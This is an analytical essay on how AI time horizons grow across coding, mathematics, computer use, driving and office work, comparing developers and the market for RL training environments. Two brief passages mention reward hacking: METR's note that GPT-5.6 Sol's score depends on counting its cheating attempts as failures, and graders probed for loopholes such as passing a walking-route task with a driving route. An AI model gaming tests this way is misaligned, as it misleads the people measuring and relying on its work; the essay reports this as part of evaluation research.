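The growth rates on the three coding benchmarks differ by a factor of about two. Kwa and colleagues found a 70-day doubling time on SWE-bench Verified, about half their figure for METR's own tasks. This may be partly because annotators estimated the human times for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, while METR's contractors started without that familiarity. METR's July study also had no SWE-bench Verified scores for o1 or o3, two of the strongest models of the period.

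Success rates on LiveCodeBench fall much more steeply with task length than those on METR's suite. For the slopes to match, the hard problems would have to take people about 40 times as long as the easy ones, which METR thought unlikely. It suspected that the hard problems need cleverer ideas, not just more time. In that case, a model can improve a lot at competitive programming while its time horizon rises only a little.

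METR could not use job prices to define a horizon on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, because OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. Price is a poor stand-in for difficulty, even though the jobs look much like the work in other software benchmarks.

Growth rates vary about as much among coding benchmarks as they do between coding, mathematics and science. A comparison this noisy could show that time horizons grow several times more slowly in driving than in software, but not that they grow, say, 30% faster in software than on science questions. An advantage of that size is quite possible if developers were slowly raising coding's share of their effort.

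### Computer use: far behind, growing as fast

When frontier models had a time horizon of around 100 minutes on software, they could only do computer-use tasks that take people a minute or two. METR put computer use about two years behind the reasoning benchmarks. That lag is consistent with the 50-fold gap in horizons, which is between five and six doublings, or just under two years at four months per doubling.

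Part of the gap may come from poor tools. OSWorld examined 550 failed attempts and found mouse clicks in the wrong place in more than 75% of them, often after the agent had written a correct plan. A reader of the preliminary version also blamed poor tools, disagreeing with Kwa's suggestion that models were bad at acting coherently over time. WebArena weakens this explanation somewhat, because models there receive the structure of the web page as text and their horizon was still about 50 times shorter.

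Computer use is close to being a checkable field that developers had neglected. A program can inspect the computer afterwards to see whether the agent changed the right file or setting, so a model can practise, but coding had a long head start. The verification explanation predicts a low time horizon that grows about as fast as software's. METR found this, but general progress predicts it too. The emphasis explanation can also fit if developers were putting a growing share of their effort into computer use by then, which seems likely because they had begun to sell agents that operate a computer.

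The growth rate is the weak part of this evidence. METR had no task-by-task results for OSWorld or WebArena, so it had to assume the slope, and it described its uncertainty about OSWorld as high. Doubling times can also be the same in two domains even if models improved more in one than in the other. Nguyen and Fithian found a range of lengths in METR's software tasks over which difficulty hardly rises. If computer tasks have a similar range, models could pass through it quickly without having improved much.

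### Driving: heavy investment and slow growth

METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement (the human taking over) as success on a one-hour task. It took the average distance between disengagements from a website that collects reports from Tesla owners, and converted it to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. It then multiplied by ln 2, about 0.69, to get the 50% time horizon. If failures come at a constant rate, one every k minutes on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), which falls to 50% at t = 0.69k. A car with a disengagement every 200 minutes would have a horizon of about 139 minutes.

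Tesla's horizon grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. The preliminary version reported a sixfold improvement in three years, or one doubling every 14 months, so even this estimate changed by about a third between versions. By either estimate, the horizon for driving has grown much more slowly than the horizon for software, although Tesla and its rivals have worked on driving for many years.

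The emphasis explanation fits poorly here if it means simply that spending more money produces fast growth. But growth should depend on how quickly effort rises, and Tesla's spending on driving was already high when the series began. The verification explanation fits better, because checking takes longer as the software improves. A program that fails once an hour gives its developers plenty of failures to learn from, but if it fails once every thousand hours, they need about a thousand hours of driving to see another. They also can't reset a road to try again, and simulation helps only to the extent that it resembles real driving.

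The comparison is still a poor test of either explanation. An hour-long drive mostly repeats the same kind of driving, so a longer horizon means fewer mistakes per minute rather than an ability to do harder things. Drivers may also switch the system on only where they expect it to work, which would lengthen the measured horizon.

Tesla may also be the wrong company to measure. A commenter on the preliminary version said that the best system is what matters, and that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, was closer to the frontier. Kwa agreed that he would like Waymo's data, but Waymo published crashes and injuries, not disengagements. He had seen claims of one disengagement every 17,000 miles but did not believe them without a precise definition. At 30 miles an hour, that rate would imply a horizon of about 390 hours, far longer than any measured on software. The growth rate at the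 frontier of driving is unknown, so the 20-month figure describes only Tesla's product.

### Nearly every benchmark is easy to score

METR's main caveat is that benchmark tasks are almost always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to improve on through RL. METR expected models to find benchmarks easier than real work in the same field, but did not know whether the gap was a constant factor or a difference in growth rate. Benchmark creators may also prefer fields where they expect progress in the following months, which would leave out slow fields.

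Eight of the nine benchmarks come with tests, answer keys or checks on the final state of a computer, and the ninth counts how often a driver takes over from the car. None needs a person to judge whether the work is good. METR noted that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, use skills that barely appear in the sample. A reader of the preliminary version asked why lawyers, doctors and accountants were missing.

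If developers' focus on coding explained the fast growth, software should outpace other checkable fields that receive a less rapidly growing share of effort. The sample includes some of those fields, and their similar growth counts against this explanation, at least in the simple form where coding alone is special. If verification explained the growth, checkable fields should outpace hard-to-check ones, but the sample has no hard-to-check fields except, perhaps, driving. The similar growth rates are therefore what one would expect if verification were the main cause, but also if every field, checkable or not, were improving at the same rate.

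Easy scoring does not guarantee early or equal progress either. METR mentions chess, Go and poker, all games that a computer can score immediately. Programs beat the best humans at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019. The size of the search, the available methods and researchers' interest all contributed to this gap of two decades.

### A speed-up in the general index

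If a growing focus on coding were the only reason that software horizons sped up after 2023, progress elsewhere should have continued at its old pace. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, helps test this. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, much like an IQ test, and harder benchmarks are more informative about the strongest models. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

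Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch fitted two straight lines, meeting at a break point, to the 17 models that set a new record. The best fit put the break on 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, which is 1.85 times as fast. The uncertainty is large, with 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break. When Epoch resampled the data, the two-line fit beat a single straight line in 80 to 90% of samples, depending on the test.

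When it launched the index, Epoch AI estimated that a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 8.3 points a year is a doubling about every seven months and 15.5 points a year is one about every four months, which are METR's two familiar figures for software. Epoch also looked for a change in the growth rate of METR's horizons and found a speed-up of about 40% in October 2024, smaller than the index's. If only coding had changed, software horizons should have sped up more than the general index, but they did not.

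The index is only partly independent of coding, because it includes programming benchmarks. Epoch AI's next analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested four measures separately: the general index, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models solve by writing code. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to part of each series and checked how well each predicted the later models. For every measure except WeirdML V2, the best predictor was one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a separate line for the others. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance, followed by growth two to three times as fast. In a later update, Epoch AI put the general index's growth at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6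 for non-reasoning models.

A cause confined to coding cannot easily explain a speed-up in mathematics. Something broader changed at about that time. Epoch points to several changes, including heavier use of RL and more computing power spent on each answer, but does not try to separate their effects. Developers' emphasis could still be the explanation if they targeted both coding and mathematics. Epoch says they did, adding that work in both fields is easy to check automatically and that work which is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

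Extra computing power can also improve a model at everything, although a developer that spends most of it on coding practice will get most of the benefit in coding. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, adopts an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons, with a range of 31 to 71%, and that growth in computing power accounts for the rest.

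WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted it best. Its programming tasks are scored automatically, so if easy verification were enough to cause a speed-up, it should have sped up like the others. But a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that RL had not focused on such restricted settings. This is some evidence that developers' choices matter within coding as well as between fields, but it is weak because Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and could easily have missed a change.

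The general index has the same gap as METR's sample. Each of its benchmarks must produce a score between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out rankings based on people's preferences, such as WebDev Arena for websites. A speed-up across many benchmarks therefore covers only fields that somebody has found a way to score. Epoch AI also warns that developers can train towards particular benchmarks.

### How the 2025 figures have aged

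The horizon lengths in METR's comparison are out of date. The best software horizons have grown from about 100 minutes to beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably, and METR has since replaced the task suite. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026) still cites computer-use horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, alongside software horizons above ten hours, but the two figures come from different years. If the gap had stayed the same, a 16-hour software horizon would correspond to a computer-use horizon of 10 to 24 minutes. Later scores on computer tasks are a better guide than this projection.

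The growth rates have held up better. METR's newer estimates of the software doubling time, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, are still within the range of two to six months that it found for reasoning benchmarks. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) applied METR's method to 50 problems published on the Project Euler website between May 2025 and April 2026. The problems need both mathematics and programming, and each has a single number as its answer. The human time for each problem came from the five fastest people to solve it. The frontier horizon rose from about five minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, to 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4 a year later, doubling about every 75 days.

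A doubling every 75 days is faster than METR's software trend over any of its usual periods, which fits METR's finding that software is not the fastest field. The estimate is fragile, though, because the trend line is based on seven models, and only three or four of the 50 problems are longer than the best models' horizons. It also depends on the software around the model. GPT-5 had a horizon of 34 minutes on its own and 86 minutes inside an agent built for these problems, a difference equal to about 100 days of progress at the measured rate. The comparison was not controlled, since the two setups got different numbers of attempts.

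Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, come closest to covering the work missing from METR's sample. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US Department of Labor catalogue of what people do in their jobs, had 41 models attempt them, and paid workers experienced in the job to rate the results. An attempt counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, frontier models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

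They calculate a doubling time of 2.7 months for office work that a program cannot easily check, which is shorter than most estimates for software. This may not mean that such work has been improving faster than code, because success on these tasks hardly depends on how long they take. Making a task ten times as long lowers the chance of success by only about 6.6 percentage points. In METR's units, that is a slope of about 0.08 per doubling of task length, compared with 0.6 for software. METR would have excluded any benchmark with a slope that flat.

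A horizon's doubling time depends on how fast success improves on tasks of a fixed length and how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When success falls only slightly with length, a small improvement moves the 50% point a long way. An increase in success from 60% to 70% over about 15 months raises the log-odds by 0.44. With a slope of 0.08 per doubling of task length, that is more than five doublings of the horizon, or one about every 2.8 months, close to the published figure. With METR's slope of 0.6, it is less than one doubling, or one about every 20 months.

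Whether software grows unusually fast depends on the unit. If software horizons double every four months at a slope of 0.6, the log-odds of success on a fixed task rise by about 0.15 a month. In Mertens and colleagues' data they rise by about 0.03 a month, a fifth as fast. The workers' own estimates of task length are rough, which flattens the slope and makes the 2.7-month doubling time look too short, and disagreement among raters may hide part of the improvement in success. The gap between 0.15 and 0.03 is still much larger than any difference among METR's coding, mathematics and science benchmarks. Software does not grow unusually fast compared with other fields that have answer keys, but it probably does compared with everyday office work.

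## Anthropic's models: a developer that concentrated on coding

A test suite checks code equally well whoever trained the model, so any differences between developers on software are more likely to come from their choices than from verifiability. Anthropic is the usual example of a coding-focused developer. If focus on coding explains the fast growth in software time horizons, Anthropic's models should lead on software and pull further ahead as that focus increases. The comparison isn't controlled, since developers also differ in computing power, staff and methods.

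### What the developers chose to build

*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, which Anthropic published when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, lists software engineering first among the model's strengths, ahead of knowledge work, vision and scientific research. Anthropic's page for a newer model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, recommends that model for technical work in coding, scientific research and finance, and Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work. These are sales pages, so they are better evidence of what Anthropic wants to sell than of how it divides its training budget.

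Anthropic's products are also consistent with a focus on coding. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools* credits Claude Code and Cowork, a similar agent for office work, with making Anthropic the preferred supplier for businesses.

OpenAI spread its work more widely than Anthropic, across a video app, a web browser, shopping, advertising and coding tools. It changed course in March 2026, when Fidji Simo, its CEO of applications, told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI could not let "side quests" distract it and that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call", according to Quartz, which cited a *Wall Street Journal* story. The following week OpenAI said it would close Sora, its video app, and stop handling purchases for shoppers, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). In July it merged Codex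 into its desktop app, introduced an agent called ChatGPT Work and retired its browser, as Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* describes.

OpenAI already sold Codex before then, and in November 2025 it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for coding. The two companies therefore differed in how much they focused on coding, and that difference probably narrowed in 2026. If it affected what their models could do, the effect should be easiest to see in models from 2024 and 2025.

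### General ability plus "Claudiness"

Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025 with a table that showed the model ahead on nineteen varied benchmarks. Benchmarks are meant to measure different things, but models tend to improve on many of them at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this pattern, using principal component analysis to see whether anything besides overall ability separates one model from another. The method looks for weighted sums of benchmark scores, called components, that account for as much of the variation between models as possible with as few sums as possible.

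The analysis included only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and used each model's best result across its reasoning settings. It estimated each missing score from the five most similar models.

The first component captured about half of the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fell between 0.19 and 0.30, on benchmarks as different as science questions, contest mathematics, programming and games. A model that scores high on this component is better at most things. In a comparison with random data of the same shape, the first component was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise.

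The table gives the benchmarks with the largest weights in the second component, whichever their sign.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office and programming tasks in a simulated software company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Tasks on a desktop computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Tasks on a desktop computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a computer game by writing code | +0.33 |
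| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

A model that was one unit above average on The Agent Company and OSWorld, and average on everything else, would score 0.77 (0.42 + 0.35) higher on this component than an average model. If it were also one unit above average on VideoMME and FrontierMath Tier 4, its score would fall by 0.61. High scores therefore go to models that act well over many steps but are relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

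The author showed the weights to a colleague, who said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's: two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all OpenAI's, including GPT-5 and o4-mini. The author thinks this matches Anthropic's known priorities and that the company is probably making its models this way on purpose.

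"Claudiness" is not quite a coding dimension, though. The two desktop benchmarks and The Agent Company together account for about 44% of the sum of its squared weights. None of the seven benchmarks with the largest weights is an ordinary programming benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic may have trained its models on computer use directly, or practice at coding with tools may have carried over to other work that takes many steps.

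The two highest scores in the ranking belong to models from 2024, while the two models from May 2025 come fourth and fifth. If Anthropic had been increasing its focus on this kind of work relative to its rivals, its newest models should have ranked highest, so the difference in focus looks steady or shrinking. A steady difference gives a developer a lead but doesn't make its horizon grow faster, so this is mild evidence that Anthropic's focus affected the level of its software ability more than the growth rate.

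### One ability, or many that developers pay for

Epoch offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. A developer can only raise that ability, which makes its models better at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many independent abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models with many skills.

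AI has at times been specialised and at times general. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could only play Go. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. Models would improve on many benchmarks at once whether progress was specialised or general, so benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

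A preference for coding could make software horizons grow faster than those in other fields only in a contingent world. In a fully deep world, Anthropic's work on coding would improve its models' mathematics equally. Epoch's author takes Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic aimed for the best agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

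The author calls this evidence "not very strong", partly because the second component is borderline. Developers' heavy spending on specialised data, such as RL environments for particular industries, might be better evidence that skills have to be trained separately. That is also inconclusive, since developers might buy the data even if RL carries over well from one task to another.

The evidence is also weaker because nobody predicted the pattern before the colleague saw the weights and recognised Claude. Estimating missing scores from similar models could make models from one family look more alike than they are.

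A better test would check whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained on follow the general component. But outsiders do not know what developers trained on, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract the most attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

If software time horizons grow fast because developers focus on coding, further progress on software depends on continued spending on it. The author sees no limit in principle to training models on every kind of task, but expects developers to keep doing so only as long as growth and investment pay for it.

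### Better at software than the overall score predicts

Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* shows that models with nearly the same general score can perform very differently on individual benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 152 on Epoch's general index, and an OpenAI model from October 2025 scores 151. But Claude solved only 14% of chess puzzles and 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, while OpenAI's model solved 48% and 20%. Both companies can easily check chess moves and these maths answers, so verifiability does not explain the gap. Compared with Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153 on the index, Claude did better on SWE-bench Verified (77% to 73%) and worse on GPQA Diamond's science questions (86% to 93%).

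Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) calculates a software index and a mathematics index for each Claude model with at least two benchmarks in each field. In most generations, including recent ones, Claude models scored higher on software than their general index predicts. They scored lower than predicted on mathematics, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general index, so the mathematics gap may be closing.

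It is tempting to plot the software index against the mathematics index over time and see which rises faster. The way Epoch builds them rules this out. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula for a model's predicted score on a benchmark:

predicted score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch first estimates all three from all benchmarks together. For the software index, it keeps D and α fixed and re-estimates C from software benchmarks alone.

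Suppose the best models' general index rises from 130 to 150 while their log-odds of success rise by 4 on a coding benchmark and by 2 on a mathematics benchmark. The joint fit matches both gains to the same 20-point rise by giving the coding benchmark an α of 0.2 and the mathematics benchmark an α of 0.1. When Epoch then works backwards from the scores, the software index rises by 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 points and the mathematics index by 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 points, so the indices don't show that coding improved twice as fast in log-odds.

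The indices can still show how one developer's models differ from the rest at a given time, as well as a sudden jump or a family of models going from weak to strong in a field. They always compare models with each other, so Claude's software advantage would shrink if rivals improved at coding, even if Anthropic changed nothing. Software benchmarks also count towards the general index, which makes a developer's strength in software look a little smaller than it is.

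By July 2026 the advantage was small. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports a software index of 161 for Claude Opus 5, two points above its general index. Claude Fable 5 had 161 on both. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led on both indices, so Anthropic no longer had the best software score despite having concentrated on coding. Epoch's rough rule is that five index points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a two-point advantage would make a horizon about a third longer.

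Anthropic had meanwhile caught up in mathematics. Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, while Fable 5 scored 88% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. By then, Anthropic's clearest lead was in office work. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Opus 5 joint first on its coding agent index, but put it 146 points ahead of the next best model, Fable 5, on its Elo-style ranking for office tasks.

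These changes fit the idea that developers choose their models' profiles and can change them within months. They do not show how Anthropic improved its models' mathematics. It may have started training seriously for mathematics, or its larger models may have become better at everything.

### Horizons compared, developer by developer

METR's task suite is mostly software, so its time horizons allow a more direct comparison. The table pairs Anthropic and OpenAI models released within about five weeks of each other. The estimates for 2025 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), with 95% intervals in brackets. The estimates for February 2026 come from akimakimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*, a newsletter that recorded METR's figures before a later correction.

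| Released | Anthropic | OpenAI | Task suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May 2025 | Claude Opus 4: 101 minutes (58–170) | o3: 121 minutes (74–201) | Newer |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1: 114 minutes (56–215) | GPT-5: 138 minutes (68–281) | Original |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5: 289 minutes (110–1,268) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 173 minutes (81–411) | Original |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: 870 minutes | GPT-5.3-Codex: 390 minutes | Newer |

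OpenAI's models had slightly longer time horizons in the spring and summer of 2025, and Anthropic's had longer ones from November. The intervals overlap in all three pairs from 2025. Anthropic's focus on coding was already visible in its 2024 models, so if that focus gave it a steady lead, the lead should have shown up by the spring of 2025.

GPT-5's later release may explain much of its lead over Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had a horizon of 101 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August, had 214 minutes on the same suite. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, 101 minutes would grow to about 152 in the 11 weeks between the releases. OpenAI's remaining advantage is about 40%, well within the error of both estimates.

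In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made recent models' time horizons up to 20% too long, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Anthropic still led after the correction. The AI news site gentic.news gives horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 5.7 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

Epoch's five-point rule gives a rough check of whether Claude Opus 4.5 has a longer horizon than its general ability implies. Opus 4.5 scores 152 on the general index and GPT-5 scores 150, so the rule predicts a horizon about 1.3 times as long as GPT-5's 214 minutes, or 282 minutes. METR measured 320 minutes, 13% longer than predicted, but the rule is no more accurate than that. For example, it predicts 182 minutes for GPT-5 from o3's horizon and index score of 147.1, and METR measured 214.

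Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro departs further from the rule, but its horizon is shorter than predicted. Its general index was 144.6, only 2.4 points below o3's, so o3's horizon should have been about 1.4 times as long. The LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* lists 39 minutes for Gemini and 92 for o3, which is 2.4 times as long. Developers' priorities may therefore have affected horizons in 2025, but Google's shortfall is clearer evidence of this than Anthropic's advantage.

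METR's choice of evaluation software also affects comparisons between developers. When METR moved its evaluations to a new software platform, it re-ran five models on the original tasks. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon went from 1.3 times o3's to 2.1 times, though neither model had changed. METR found that only GPT-4o and o3, both OpenAI models, scored significantly better on the old platform, and it thinks they may have been sensitive to the software around them.

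A main author of the time horizon work warned in a January post for METR (2026) that readers overstate the measurements' precision. The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* goes further, arguing that the confidence intervals are too wide to distinguish models released within a year of each other. It also questions whether Claude Opus 4.6 could really be as far ahead of the trend as its estimate suggests.

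### How fast each developer's horizon grew

A developer's growth rate matters more than its lead at any one date for judging whether a focus on coding explains the fast growth in time horizons. On the newer suite, Anthropic's horizon doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI's doubled every 140 days, rising from 121 minutes for o3 in April to about 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2 in December. Anthropic's horizon grew somewhat faster, but the difference could come from a single estimate.

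Extending both series to February 2026 changes the result. Claude Opus 4.6 lowers Anthropic's doubling time to 90 days, while OpenAI's rises to 175 days because GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2. On these estimates, Anthropic's horizon was growing almost twice as fast as OpenAI's, as the emphasis explanation predicts for a developer that is increasing its focus on coding. But METR's estimates for horizons this long can normally be off by a factor of two, and if Opus 4.6's true horizon were half the estimate, Anthropic's doubling time would be 121 days.

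OpenAI's turn to coding in March 2026 could in principle provide another test. GPT-5.4, released that month, had a horizon of about 5.7 hours, and in June METR put GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours. OpenAI's horizon thus roughly doubled in under four months, faster than over the previous year. However, METR gets 11.3 hours by counting attempts to cheat as failures. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. OpenAI may also have begun training GPT-5.6 Sol before it announced the turn to coding. METR has no horizons for some of the models in between, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and tells readers not to treat its tracker as a complete record.

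OpenAI's doubling time of 140 days up to December 2025 is close to METR's 131 days for the whole frontier since 2023. Software horizons were growing fast even at a company that was also building a video app and a browser, so Anthropic's stronger focus on coding cannot have produced the fast trend. But OpenAI was also training heavily on code. If every leading developer raised coding's share of its effort at about the same time, their horizons would all speed up together, and comparing developers would not reveal the effect.

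## Office and computer work: training money spent outside coding

Office work is another way to test whether developers' focus explains the growth, because they began spending heavily on it later than on coding. Developers now pay for models to practise filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records, and nobody can write a test suite for much of that work. If effort drives growth, time horizons on office work should grow faster as spending rises, but if growth depends on how easily the work can be verified, they should grow slowly despite the spending.

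### Who sells practice, and what it costs

Developers rarely publish what they buy, so most of what outsiders know about the RL environment market comes from people who work in it. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI's newsletter, gathered answers from 18 people at environment startups and AI developers. Environment builders include small specialised startups, older data companies such as Surge and Mercor that can hire experts quickly, developers' own teams, and software companies that help build environments around their own products. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 startups selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers.

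| What developers pay for | Typical price |
|---|---|
| A copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | Around $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 for complex software engineering |
| A contract with one supplier | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Computing power to train on one task | About $2,400, as estimated by Mechanize, which sells environments |

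An office environment's cost can be spread over hundreds of tasks. If a $300,000 copy of Slack supports 200 tasks, that is $1,500 per task. Paying an expert $1,000 to write each task brings the total to $2,500, about as much as the computing power to train on it. Expensive environments might therefore double the cost of training, but they would not make it a hundred times higher.

Developers spend large sums on environments, but much less than they spend on computing. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. They put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing power for research and development at about $19 billion.

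How developers divide this money between code and other fields is unknown. Barber and Denain's interviewees said code and maths environments were the most plentiful, thought maths might be shrinking, and expected office workflows to grow quickly. Kourabi and Patel also rank coding first in demand. They think that Anthropic has made computer use a high priority, that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites, and that spending on photography, music and design has picked up. Neither article gives percentages. Office work's share of effort has probably risen, but the evidence comes from people in the industry, some of whom sell the environments.

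One startup founder told Barber and Denain that developers look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable, and that office workflows are "perfect for that." A program can compare a pivot table with a reference solution, or check that an agent changed the right customer record. Developers are probably buying the most checkable part of office work first, so office work is a less clean test of the verification explanation than it seems.

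### Building a coding task and an office task

SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks, shows how much of the work of building such tasks can be automated. Kourabi and Patel describe the process and expect developers to use a similar one.

The pipeline starts with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 30,000 projects on GitHub. It keeps accepted pull requests that solved a clearly described problem and added or changed tests. A language model then reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing it. The pipeline then runs the tests before and after the accepted change. At least one test must fail before the change, all the failing tests must pass after it, and tests that passed before must still pass. About 5% of the pull requests meet these conditions, leaving 21,336 tasks.

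Programmers had already done most of the expensive work before the pipeline started, by finding the problem, solving it and writing tests to prove the solution worked. When real bugs run short, a program can make more. SWE-smith, another published method, has a language model install a project and then plants errors in working code, for example by deleting a loop or swapping the two branches of a condition. It keeps every error that makes at least one existing test fail. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. Kourabi and Patel believe demand for code is so high that companies are buying defunct startups for their private repositories.

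Office work has no public record comparable to coding's. Companies seldom share their expense claims or purchase orders, and the files they do share come without a program to check their quality. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes how its builders made 108 office and computer tasks by hand. These tasks are for testing models, not training them, but a training environment needs the same parts.

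To build computer tasks for AI agents, annotators first learned the software from tutorials and manuals. They then wrote an instruction and defined the correct final state, and a second annotator looked for ambiguities. The team built its own copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, and filled them with a fictional user's records, making sure that dates and amounts agreed across all the sites. In one task, the agent must submit a travel expense claim. It has to find receipts in the email inbox, match them to charges in the bank account and recover an employee number from an old claim. A new email arrives halfway through and changes what the agent has to submit. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask a simulated user, which answers only from facts the builders gave it.

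The builders next set up the grading, with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Programs check most of these by inspecting the final files and records. A language model judges what programs cannot, such as whether an email suits its recipient, and its judgments account for about 12% of the total score. Two people then completed each task, and several AI agents attempted it so that the builders could look for loopholes. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the stops, an agent could pass with a driving route.

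The builders also asked a language model to propose tasks. It worked quickly, but its proposals had unrealistic files, unrelated steps strung together and loopholes in the scoring. The builders used them only for ideas, and trained annotators supplied about 90% of the final tasks. Software has an advantage here that is hard to match in office work by spending more money, because a failing test can confirm a planted bug, while someone has to read an invented expense claim to see whether it makes sense.

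Even so, the cost looks manageable for a large developer. Buying as many office tasks as DeepSeek had coding tasks, at $200 to $2,000 each, would cost between $5 million and $49 million. Barber and Denain's interviewees complained less about cost than about managing experts and keeping quality high as the number of tasks grows. One researcher said that many sellers offer hastily made, buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. Some owners of the original software also resist its use by AI agents. Amazon blocks most AI agents from its shopping site and has sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its shopping agent.

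### What a lenient judge does to learning

Where no program can check the result, a developer can pay an expert to write a rubric, a list of things that a good answer must do. A rubric for a sales presentation might require it to state the price, answer the client's question and use the latest figures. A language model then uses the rubric to grade thousands of attempts. Firms such as Mercor sell rubrics in many fields, and some startups are trying to get models to write them. Kourabi and Patel attribute models' improvement at spreadsheets and presentations to additional RL, but this is an industry judgment, not the result of a controlled experiment.

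Programs that check office work make mistakes too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models judged every attempt, and people judged all those on which the models disagreed and a sample of the rest. Of the failure verdicts, 15.3% were wrong. In most of these the grader had rejected a valid solution, and in the others the task was impossible, such as reading the battery level of a machine with no battery. The error rate varied with the kind of check. There were no wrong verdicts among 24 attempts where the program compared records in a company database, but five among 23 on a web benchmark that often matches the text of an answer. The review covered only failures, so it could not count bad work that had passed.

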